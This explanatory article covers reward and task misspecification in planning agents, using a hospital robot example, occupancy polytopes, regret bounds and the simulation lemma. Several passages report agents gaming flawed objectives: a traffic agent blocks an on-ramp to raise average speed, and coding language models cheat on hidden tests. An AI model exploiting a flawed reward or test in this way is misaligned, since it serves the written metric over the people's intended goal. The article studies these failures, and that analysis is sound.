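# Reward and task misspecification in planning agents

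## What is a planning agent told, and where can the telling go wrong?

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by using a model of their effects to search for the behaviour that scores best under an objective. Navigation apps, warehouse robots and many self-driving cars contain such planners. Someone has to supply the objective and the model. The person who wants a task done, called the supervisor, must translate that wish into numbers or formulas that a search algorithm can use, and reward and task misspecification are errors made in that translation. Better search does not remove these errors and only makes the planner carry out the wrong task more reliably. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, trace this worry back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

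### A delivery robot with three routes

For example, a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a clinic across the site. The direct corridor takes 4 minutes but runs through a ward where patients are asleep, and the staff consider disturbing them as bad as 5 extra minutes of travel. An outdoor path takes 6 minutes and disturbs nobody. A third route, over a footbridge, takes 3 minutes when the bridge is open. When it is closed, the robot has to turn back, and the whole trip takes 10 minutes. The bridge is open half the time, and the robot cannot tell whether it is open until it gets there.

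| Route | Minutes | Disturbance | Intended cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward corridor | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Outside path | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Footbridge | 3 or 10, equally likely | 0 | 6.5 |

The outside path is the right choice because it is half a minute faster than the bridge on average. On a day when the bridge is open, a robot that takes the path arrives three minutes later than it could have, even though nobody made a mistake.

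### The task as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually write a task like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses the standard form, a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma, s_0\rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $s_0$ is the starting state. The transition model $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the score for taking $a$ in $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. It can be read as impatience or, as *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) points out, as a probability of $1-\gamma$, at each step, that the process stops.

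In the hospital example, $s_0$ is the pharmacy, where the robot has three actions. Taking the corridor or the path leads straight to a delivery, with rewards of −9 and −6 respectively. Heading for the bridge has a reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to one of two states, with the robot at either an open bridge or a closed one. Crossing the open bridge has a reward of −3, while turning back from the closed one and going round has a reward of −10. These last two rewards cover the whole trip. Every trip ends, so the example needs no discounting and sets $\gamma = 1$.

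A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards from $s_0$ onwards, and the planner's job is to find the policy with the highest value. There is a second way to arrive at the same number, which most of the theory of misspecification relies on. The occupancy frequency of a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

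$$x^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

Writing out the value and swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$V^\pi = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)\,R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} x^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

So one can also compute a policy's expected total reward by multiplying each state-action pair's occupancy, the average number of times it occurs, by its reward and adding the results. The policy that tries the bridge sets out once, then crosses half the time and turns back half the time, so its total is $1\times 0 + \tfrac12(-3) + \tfrac12(-10) = -6.5$. The outside path has only one state-action pair, with occupancy 1 and reward −6, so its total is −6.

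Some papers, such as *TRAM* (2024), which is about adapting agents to risk, multiply every frequency by $1-\gamma$ so that the frequencies sum to one. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe the frequencies as numbers between 0 and 1, which fits this scaled version, but their equations use the unscaled version, whose frequencies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The choice makes no substantive difference as long as it is applied consistently.

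Those equations form a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The program looks for the frequencies $x$ that maximise $\sum x(s,a)R(s,a)$, subject to one constraint for every state:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s)$$

where $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The constraint is bookkeeping: visits to a state must match the visits that flow into it, plus one if the robot starts there. What makes the program worth writing out is where its ingredients sit. The reward appears only in the sum to maximise, and the transition model only in the constraints. A wrong reward therefore puts wrong prices on things the robot really can do. A wrong transition model leaves the prices alone and misstates what the robot can do.

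### Facts, actions and goals

Symbolic planning describes the same sort of task with logic instead of numbers. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets out the classical version, in which a state is the set of facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The goal is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to any state in which all the goal facts hold, whatever else may be true there.

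Planning tasks are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues devised it for a planning competition and described it in *PDDL* (1998). They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, without advice on how to search. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts and the actions. The problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal, and many problem files can share one domain file.

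Fox and Long (2003) give a short example in *PDDL2.1* with one action, drive. A vehicle can drive to a place if the place is accessible to it and it has fuel, and driving changes its position and lowers its fuel by one level. In the problem file, a truck in Rome with half a tank must get to Paris. But the published line that makes Paris accessible to the truck from Rome has a typo ("acessible"). Read literally, the file leaves only the route through Berlin, which takes two drives, and half a tank is enough for only one, so the task has no solution. A syntax checker should catch the typo, since the domain file declares no such predicate, but it would pass a file in which the line was missing.

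A goal alone does not rank plans, since all three hospital routes end with the medicine delivered. Fox and Long therefore added an optional metric to the problem file, such as minimising total fuel. Apart from the plan's total time, the metric can use only quantities that the actions in the domain file track. Their vehicle example tracks fuel but not distance, so a problem file cannot specify the shortest drive until somebody edits the drive action. Similarly, a metric that accounts for the sleeping patients needs a counter in the domain file that goes up by 5 when the robot passes through the ward. The objective is split between the two files, and a person who checks only one can miss a gap.

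Metrics can also go wrong in a way that bare goals can't. Fox and Long imagine a metric that rewards fuel left in the tank, in a domain with a refuelling action. A planner can then raise its score by refuelling vehicles that don't need it. If tank size is unlimited, there is no best plan, because one more refuelling always improves the score.

(The bridge is awkward for classical PDDL. Each action has one definite outcome, so a bridge that is open half the time needs an extension of the language or a simplification of the facts.)

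### Why rewards and costs are the same kind of object

The table above lists costs and the MDP lists negative rewards, which differ only in sign. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to cost multiplied by −1 in motion planning and control theory. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that for any objective that is linear in the sequence of step costs, such as total or discounted cost, a policy minimises the cost exactly when it maximises the negated cost.

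A task with a goal can also be written as an MDP in which every step has a negative reward and reaching a goal state ends the run. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, treat planning and reinforcement learning as two ways of solving one problem. By their definitions, a planner uses a model that it can query at any state in any order and keeps only a temporary solution for the states at hand, while a reinforcement learner stores a solution for all states, often without a model.

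Much of the research on badly designed objectives comes from reinforcement learning, and only some of it applies directly to planners. Knox and colleagues, for instance, audited the reward functions in 19 papers on learning to drive. Findings of that sort carry over, because a reward function that ranks a bad drive above a good one would still do so if a planner used it as a cost function. Findings about what trained agents did carry over less directly. A learner may never discover the behaviour that a bad reward favours, whereas a planner with a good model would find it. A learner without a model also has no transition model to get wrong.

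Flipping the sign is harmless, but moving from total to discounted cost can change the task. Georgiev and colleagues describe a line of positions from 0 to 5 with the goal at 5, where a move from position $x$ costs $x+1$. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall at 0 costs 1 per step for ever, so its total cost is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, pushing for ever costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the walk costs about 11.4, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Georgiev and colleagues take this as a reason to avoid discounting in robotics and to state costs in physical units such as time or energy. Even someone who finds that too strict should treat the discount factor as part of the written objective, because a bad discount factor can distort the task as much as a bad reward can.

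### Where errors enter

The most familiar error arises from a difference between the written reward, which the planner receives, and the intended reward, which would rank behaviours as the supervisor does, if such a function exists. The two can differ without harm, but the written reward is misspecified if the best policy under it is not one the supervisor wanted. One example is a cost function for the hospital robot that counts minutes but leaves out the sleeping patients. For symbolic goals, *Goal Alignment* uses a stricter test, by which a stated goal is misaligned if even one plan achieves it without achieving the intended goal. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, someone who wants good tea asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot makes it with the nearest leaves, which are stale remnants at the bottom of the cupboard.

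The transition model can also differ from the world, for example if the robot's figure for how often the bridge is open is out of date. The robot may then choose the wrong route even if its objective is perfect.

These two errors have partly different causes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish not knowing how the world works from not having had the time and effort to write down what one knows. Both can cause errors in the transition model, but on their account only the second can cause errors in the reward, because they assume that a person with enough time could in principle specify their own preferences. If so, counting how often the bridge is open can correct the model, but surveying the building can't determine how much a woken patient should weigh against a late delivery. The assumption is generous, because the staff may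 have no settled view on that trade-off to write down.

The supervisor can also be wrong about the agent. People choose an objective by imagining what the agent will do with it, and they may have the wrong agent in mind. In the tea example, the user suggests that the robot fetch a ladder and climb it to take the good leaves from the top, but the robot can't climb ladders. *Expectation Alignment* extends the idea to rewards, expressing the supervisor's wishes as limits on how often the robot visits certain states. A reward can then be exactly right for the robot the supervisor imagines but wrong for the real one.

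Model mismatch is a difference between any two of three things: the world, the planner's transition model, and the supervisor's beliefs about the agent. Task misspecification is the broadest term and covers any error in the planning problem, including a wrong starting state or a missing road to Paris. The usual measure of the damage is regret, which is how much worse the chosen policy does in the real world than the best available one, judged by the intended reward. The outside path has a regret of zero.

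### When the search is at fault

A planner can also search badly even when its task is specified correctly. Georgiev and colleagues ran several algorithms on a grid maze in which one move in a thousand went astray. Value iteration, a standard planning method that works from the full model, never needed more than 66 steps to reach the goal. On the same maze with the same costs, Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, took 27,731 steps on its worst run when it always picked the action that currently looked best. It had the right value for the starting position in every run but not for the maze as a whole, so a stray move probably took it somewhere it had barely explored. Adding some random exploration cut its worst run to 66 or 67 steps.

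More or better search fixes that kind of failure, and planners have become good at search. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave 360 PDDL tasks to language models and classical planners. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner solved 234. A validation program checked every plan the models produced against the PDDL files, so a failed search showed up as a missing or invalid plan. When the files misspecify the task, the plan still passes because the validator uses the same wrong files as the planner. Zuo and colleagues therefore warn that a file can be solvable and still describe a different problem from the one the user had in mind.

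## How does an error in the reward change what the planner does?

An error in the reward changes how the planner ranks the robot's options, but not the options themselves. If the best option still ranks first, the planner chooses it and the error does no harm. A slightly larger error can make the planner choose a much worse option.

### Corners of a polytope

The hospital robot has five state-action pairs: taking the corridor, taking the outside path, heading for the bridge, crossing it, and turning back from it. In that order, the occupancy frequencies are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the corridor policy, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the path and (0, 0, 1, ½, ½) for the bridge. A robot that chooses the corridor or the path with equal probability has frequencies (½, ½, 0, 0, 0), halfway between the points for those two routes. Every mixture of the three routes lies in the triangle with these three points as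 its corners.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case. In any finite MDP, the achievable state-action frequencies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, whose corners all belong to deterministic policies. The reward is a direction in the same space. A policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so the planner looks for the point furthest in the reward's direction. At least one corner is always optimal.

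Each corner is the best choice for a range of reward directions. An error that keeps the reward's direction within that range doesn't change the planner's choice. If the error moves the direction outside the range, the planner switches to another corner. At the point where it switches, the two corners score the same under the written reward, but their scores under the intended reward may differ greatly.

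Suppose the hospital staff write a disturbance weight of $w$ where they should have written 5. The corridor then has a written cost of $4+w$, compared with 6 for the path and 6.5 for the bridge, so the planner chooses the corridor if $w$ is below 2.

| Written weight $w$ | Corridor's written cost | Route chosen | Intended cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | Outside path | 6 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 6.1 | Outside path | 6 | 0 |
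| 1.9 | 5.9 | Ward corridor | 9 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | Ward corridor | 9 | 3 |

Lowering the weight from 5 to 2.1 causes no regret, but lowering it further to 1.9 causes a regret of 3. Leaving the patients out altogether also gives a regret of 3. Raising the weight causes no regret in this building, since even a weight of 500 sends the robot along the path, but it can in others. If the bridge were gone and the path took 12 minutes, the corridor would be the right route, with an intended cost of 9, and any weight above 8 would send the robot outside, for a regret of 3.

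### How much an error can cost

There is a limit to the damage. Suppose the written reward $\hat R$ differs from the intended reward $R$ by at most $e$ for every state and action. If the transition model is right and the planner finds the best policy under $\hat R$, then

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof needs only the occupancy frequencies. For any policy $\pi$, the written value $\hat V^\pi$ and the intended value $V^\pi$ use the same frequencies, which sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

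$$|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi| = \Big|\sum_{s,a} x^\pi(s,a)\,\big(\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)\big)\Big| \le e\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a) = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the intended reward and $\hat\pi$ the one the planner picks. The regret splits into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi} = \big(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

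The outer two brackets are each at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The middle one can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat R$. Adding all three gives the bound.

In the worst case, the written reward undervalues the best policy by $e$ at every step and overvalues a rival policy by the same amount. The resulting loss grows with the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step can reduce the total discounted true reward by up to 20.

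The hospital example has no discounting, so the expected number of actions in a trip replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. That number is 1 for both the corridor and the path. At $w=1.9$ the error is 3.1, so the bound is 6.2, and the regret is 3. At $w=2.1$ the bound is 5.8, but the regret is zero. The size of an error in the reward limits the regret but is a poor predictor of it, because the regret depends on whether the error changes which route scores highest.

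### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

A bad disturbance weight is a fairly tame mistake, because the formula at least contains everything the staff care about. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three kinds of error:

- **Wrong weights:** the reward covers the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong.
- **Wrong concept:** the reward measures something else in place of what matters, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
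- **Wrong scope:** the reward measures the right thing in only part of the domain. A city that monitors traffic only on its highways may push congestion into side streets.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tests nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. It trains neural networks of increasing size on each faulty reward, then scores their behavior by the intended reward.

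| Task | Fault in the written reward | Kind | Did the intended reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
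| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases and wrong concepts in three of four, but nine hand-made cases are too few to rank the kinds of error. A "no" in the table is provisional, because the intended reward did fall under the Riverraid reward that neglects smooth movement when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer.

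The clearest example is a highway with an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the written reward is average speed. Small networks learn to let their car merge, which slows the traffic a little. Networks above a certain size stop the car on the ramp. Average speed goes up because the many cars on the highway no longer brake for it, but its passengers stay stuck. Blocking the ramp was probably the best corner of the polytope all along, and the small networks never reached it. If so, a planner with a good model and a thorough search would block the ramp from the start.

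The written rewards were not obviously bad, since in most of these tasks they were positively correlated with the intended rewards over the agents' own behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) returned to the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and again found that the two rewards agreed well under an ordinary policy, but that optimising the written one still led to reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in the written reward. Keeping an agent's occupancy frequencies close to those of the ordinary policy prevented this better than keeping its action probabilities close. This makes sense because a small change in actions can take an agent to very different states.

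### Does a stronger optimiser do more harm?

The 2022 results concern trained agents, for which "stronger" mostly meant a bigger network. Later work on language models that write code has not found a consistent trend. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models show a smaller gap between their performance on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never closes. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheat less, though it notes that the cheating may only have moved to harder tasks. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which hacking appears only above a certain model size. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about scale, because training, prompting and choice of task vary along with size in comparisons between models. A stronger language model may also be better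 at working out what the user meant, whereas extra search does not give that ability to a planner that takes its reward literally.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this with value iteration, a planning method, on small random tasks with random pairs of written and intended rewards. They gradually increased how strongly the policy favoured high-scoring actions. In 19.3% of the experiments the intended reward first rose and then fell, as in Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The intended reward rises at first because optimising the written reward moves the policy in roughly the right direction, until it reaches a face of the polytope. From there, the policy can gain written reward only by moving along the face, which may lead away from the intended optimum. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% doesn't estimate how often people's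 own reward functions fail. Given a limit on the angle between the two rewards, stopping the optimisation early prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Bakshi and Bose (2026) ran the most direct test in *Goodhart in the Planner*, using robot planners that score plans with a reward model learned from people's comparisons of short clips. At each step, the planner takes a plan from a policy copied from demonstrations, samples 256 variations on it, and executes the first action of their weighted average. Harder search puts more of the weight on the top-scoring plans. In most of the experiments, the planner used the true simulator as its transition model, so only the reward could be wrong.

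One task was to open a drawer with a simulated robot arm. Without search, the copied policy opened it in 10 of 10 runs. Hard search against a reward learned from 300 human comparisons opened it in 0 of 20 runs, and the intended return was 76% lower. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With the intended reward, the same hard search beat the copied policy, so search alone did not cause the failure.

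The learned reward predicted 97% of held-out human judgments, but those judgments were about recorded behaviour, and the planner needed a ranking of its own candidate plans. A similar reward model, trained on 500 synthetic labels, got 88% of held-out comparisons right, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the intended return. Much of the trouble with the human labels came from 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, and in none when they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided.

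Search can help even with a learned reward. On a window-opening task it helped with every amount of labelled data, and with 2,000 synthetic labels it was no longer harmful on the drawer task, though it still was on a plate-sliding task. All of these results come from simulation, most rest on 10 runs, and Bakshi and Bose supplied the human labels themselves. Still, the results are good evidence that a planner can do worse by searching harder, and that a reward's accuracy on old data is a poor guide to whether it will.

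### Means mistaken for ends

Rewarding the steps that lead to a goal as well as the goal itself is an easy mistake to make and an unusually dangerous one. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives chess as a rare case where the right reward is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A player protects the queen because it helps to win the game, so protecting it needs no reward of its own. In messier tasks, people tend to reward such steps too. Designers do this on purpose to speed up learning, and people who compare two clips of behaviour do it without noticing when they favour the one that looks more promising.

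Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define this error exactly. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run. A state's value $V_*(s)$ is the extra reward, over and above that long-run average, that the best policy expects to collect after starting from $s$. The written reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, for some constants $c>0$ and $k$ and some $\beta$ between 0 (excluded) and 1,

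$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

The constants are there because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best. $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. When it is 1, the written reward depends only on promise.

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | Intended reward | Effect of "move" | Effect of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
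| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise no change | No change |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | No change |
| Terminal goal | $M$ | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

With $M=20$ and $\epsilon=1/100$, an agent that always moves waits 100 steps on average in the common state, then receives a reward of $-1$ at the instrumental goal and $20$ at the terminal goal. Its total reward is 19 per round trip, which averages 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. No policy does better.

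Now suppose the written reward is 1 at the instrumental goal and correct everywhere else. Under this reward, always moving averages $(1+20)/102$, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal forever averages 1. The planner therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there. Under the intended reward, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result in this task.

This happens whenever two conditions hold. The written reward at the instrumental goal must exceed the written reward at the common state, or the agent might as well never leave. It must also beat the round trip:

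$$\hat r(\text{instrumental}) > \frac{\hat r(\text{common}) + \epsilon\,\hat r(\text{terminal})}{1+\epsilon}.$$

With these numbers, the right-hand side is about 0.2, so any written reward above that traps the agent. By the definition, a written reward of 1 is a conflation of degree 0.10, but a degree just over 0.06 is enough to trap the agent.

Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is that, for any positive minimum degree of conflation $\beta$, the planner earns −1 per step once $M is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The proof, in a longer version with the same title (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), uses $\epsilon<\beta/3$ and $M>9/\beta^2$. With $\beta=0.1$, $M$ must exceed 900, far more than the 20 that sufficed here, so these conditions are stricter than necessary.

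The second theorem shows how conflation can arise. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge each step by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends. The standard learning method assumes that they judge by reward alone. Given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the reward it learns is the value function, up to a constant. By the third theorem, a reward learned this way traps the agent in the three-state example whenever $M>(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. For $\epsilon=1/100$, that is any $M$ above about 1.01, which covers nearly every case in which the terminal goal is worth reaching.

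The actual loss is about 1.2 per step, which is within the earlier bound. The written reward is off by 2 at one state, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4 per step. An error of 2 is small compared with the prize of 20 but huge compared with the 0.19 per step that the best policy can earn. The polytope here is a very flat triangle, because no policy can spend more than about 1% of its time at the terminal goal. A small tilt in the reward is therefore enough to move the best point from one corner to another.

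Marklund and colleagues' first theorem covers only the three-state example. They leave a general theorem to future work, but expect the same problem wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding states are easy to revisit. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict to hold exactly in real settings. Their best real example is an agent that earlier researchers trained on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This example fits the theory well, but it comes from one video game and involves a trained agent.

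### How much must a safe objective contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (March 2026) prove a lower bound on how much a designer would have to specify before full optimisation became safe. They consider objectives that score only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and the agent then learns exactly how its environment works and finds the best policy for that objective.

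They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the results of two policies. The first is chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The second perfectly optimises a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. A very capable robot with this policy might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

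The main theorem concerns the number of bits of information that the written reward $\hat r$ carries about the intended reward $r^*$. If the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold, then

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, q\big), \qquad d(a\|b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where this average is highest. $q$ is the average result of optimising an unrelated reward, plus half the standard deviation. Roughly, $d$ reflects how much it takes to specify one acceptable outcome, and $1/p$ is the number of fallbacks the designer must list in case that outcome is unattainable.

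Whether the total is out of reach depends on the numbers. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $q=0.001$ and $p$ of one in a million, the bound is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive totals by arguing that an outcome is an entire history of prompts, data and logs, that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of them. The hospital robot can reliably deliver by the corridor or the outside path, so its $1/p$ would be close to 1 and the theorem would require very little information.

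The most important assumption is that the intended rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that a flood in one ward is bad would give no information about a flood in the next. Human preferences are correlated across outcomes, and a short instruction can rule out an enormous number of outcomes at once. A second theorem partly addresses this objection by sorting outcomes into groups, with identical rewards inside a group and independent rewards between groups. The same formula holds, with $p$ now measured for whole groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable agent could almost always reach some member of a group as broad as "the hospital runs normally", so the bound would shrink. The proofs also require the set of outcomes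 the agent can reach to be independent of which outcomes are good.

A third theorem covers weaker optimisation. If some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer supplies, some written reward, optimised to a sufficiently gentle degree, beats the best uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that degree. The results also don't cover an agent that keeps revising its objective as it gets feedback or asks questions, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising way to avoid the problem.

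## How does an error in the transition model change what the planner does?

An error in the transition model moves the corners of the polytope, so the planner may choose a corner that no policy can reach in the real building.

Suppose the hospital robot has the correct reward, but its map marks the footbridge as always open. In the planner's model, the bridge policy has the occupancy frequencies (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) instead of (0, 0, 1, ½, ½). The planner computes an expected trip time of 3 minutes for the bridge and 6 for the outside path, so it sends the robot to the bridge, where trips actually average 6.5 minutes. The estimate is off by 3.5 minutes, but the regret is only 0.5 minutes because the outside path would have taken 6.

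If the bridge has probability $p$ of being open in the model, the expected time for trying it, in minutes, is $3p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 7p$. This falls below 6 once $p$ exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. An estimate of 55% in the map therefore does no harm, while an estimate of 60% adds half a minute per trip on average.

Underestimating how often the bridge is open does no harm here either, since the path is the right choice anyway. But if the bridge were really open 90% of the time, trying it would take 3.7 minutes on average, and a robot that assumed 50% would lose 2.3 minutes per trip by taking the path. It would also never go near the bridge, so its own trips would never expose the mistake. A robot that overestimates how often the bridge is open, by contrast, collects evidence against its map every time it finds the bridge closed.

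### Two errors at once

Now suppose the written reward leaves out the sleeping patients, so that the corridor has a written cost of 4.

| Written reward | Bridge in the model | Route chosen | Intended cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Open half the time | Outside path | 6 | 0 |
| Correct | Always open | Footbridge | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Omits patients | Always open | Footbridge | 6.5 | 0.5 |
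| Omits patients | Open half the time | Ward corridor | 9 | 3 |

With both errors, the regret is 0.5. Correcting only the map raises it to 3, because only the wrong map kept the robot out of the ward. A robot that updated its map from experience would make this correction itself. It would use the bridge at first, then start waking patients once its estimate of $p$ fell below 6/7, where the bridge's expected cost rises above 4. Because the robot would start waking patients after its map changed, the staff would probably blame the update.

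Correcting the reward first would have been safe in this case, but it is not always safe. If the written reward had penalized crossing the bridge by 5 too much, the total penalty for the bridge, modelled as always open, would have been 8, and the robot would have taken the path with no regret. Correcting only that reward would have sent the robot to the bridge. Because one error can hide another, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that the reward and the model are each right, and repairing either one calls for a new test of the whole system.

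### The simulation lemma

The standard limit on the damage from a wrong transition model is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern form and its proof. It measures the distance between two probability distributions by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. For the bridge, the distance between "always open" and "open half the time" is |1 − ½| + |0 − ½| = 1. (Some papers use total variation distance, which is half of this.)

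Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest L1 distance, over all states and actions, between the true transition probabilities $T$ and the model's $\hat T$. The reward is correct. Take any policy, write $a$ for the action it chooses in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ be its value from $s$ in the world and in the model. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

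$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T(s,a,s')-\hat T(s,a,s')\big)V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s,a,s')\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big).$$

The sum on the right is an average of the same kind of gap one step later, so it can't exceed $\Delta$, the largest gap at any state.

The sum on the left takes one trick. The differences $T-\hat T$ add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every $V(s')$ changes nothing. All values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size, so this sum is at most $\epsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. Therefore

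$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, values run from 0 to 100. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 means that the model moves at most half a percentage point of probability to the wrong next states at each step. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, so this small error could make the value estimate wrong by about half of that range.

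A reward error of 0.01 per step, by comparison, can shift the value by at most 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the squared horizon in the lemma that reward error is not severe compared with model error. That is fair for errors of equal numerical size, but the mistakes people make vary in size. Leaving out the patients, for example, was an error of 5 in a task where the best route costs 6.

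The true worst case is somewhat milder than 49.5. The proof charges for a fresh loss of probability at every step, although a model that has already gone astray can't go astray again with the same probability. Lobel and Parr keep track of the probability that is left and get an exact maximum, which with a correct reward is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

For the same numbers, this is 33.1. With a discount factor of 0.999, the exact maximum error in the value estimates is 833. The older formula gives 4,995, which is useless because no value can exceed 1,000. The regret is at most twice the error in the value estimates, by the same three-bracket argument that bounded the regret from a wrong reward.

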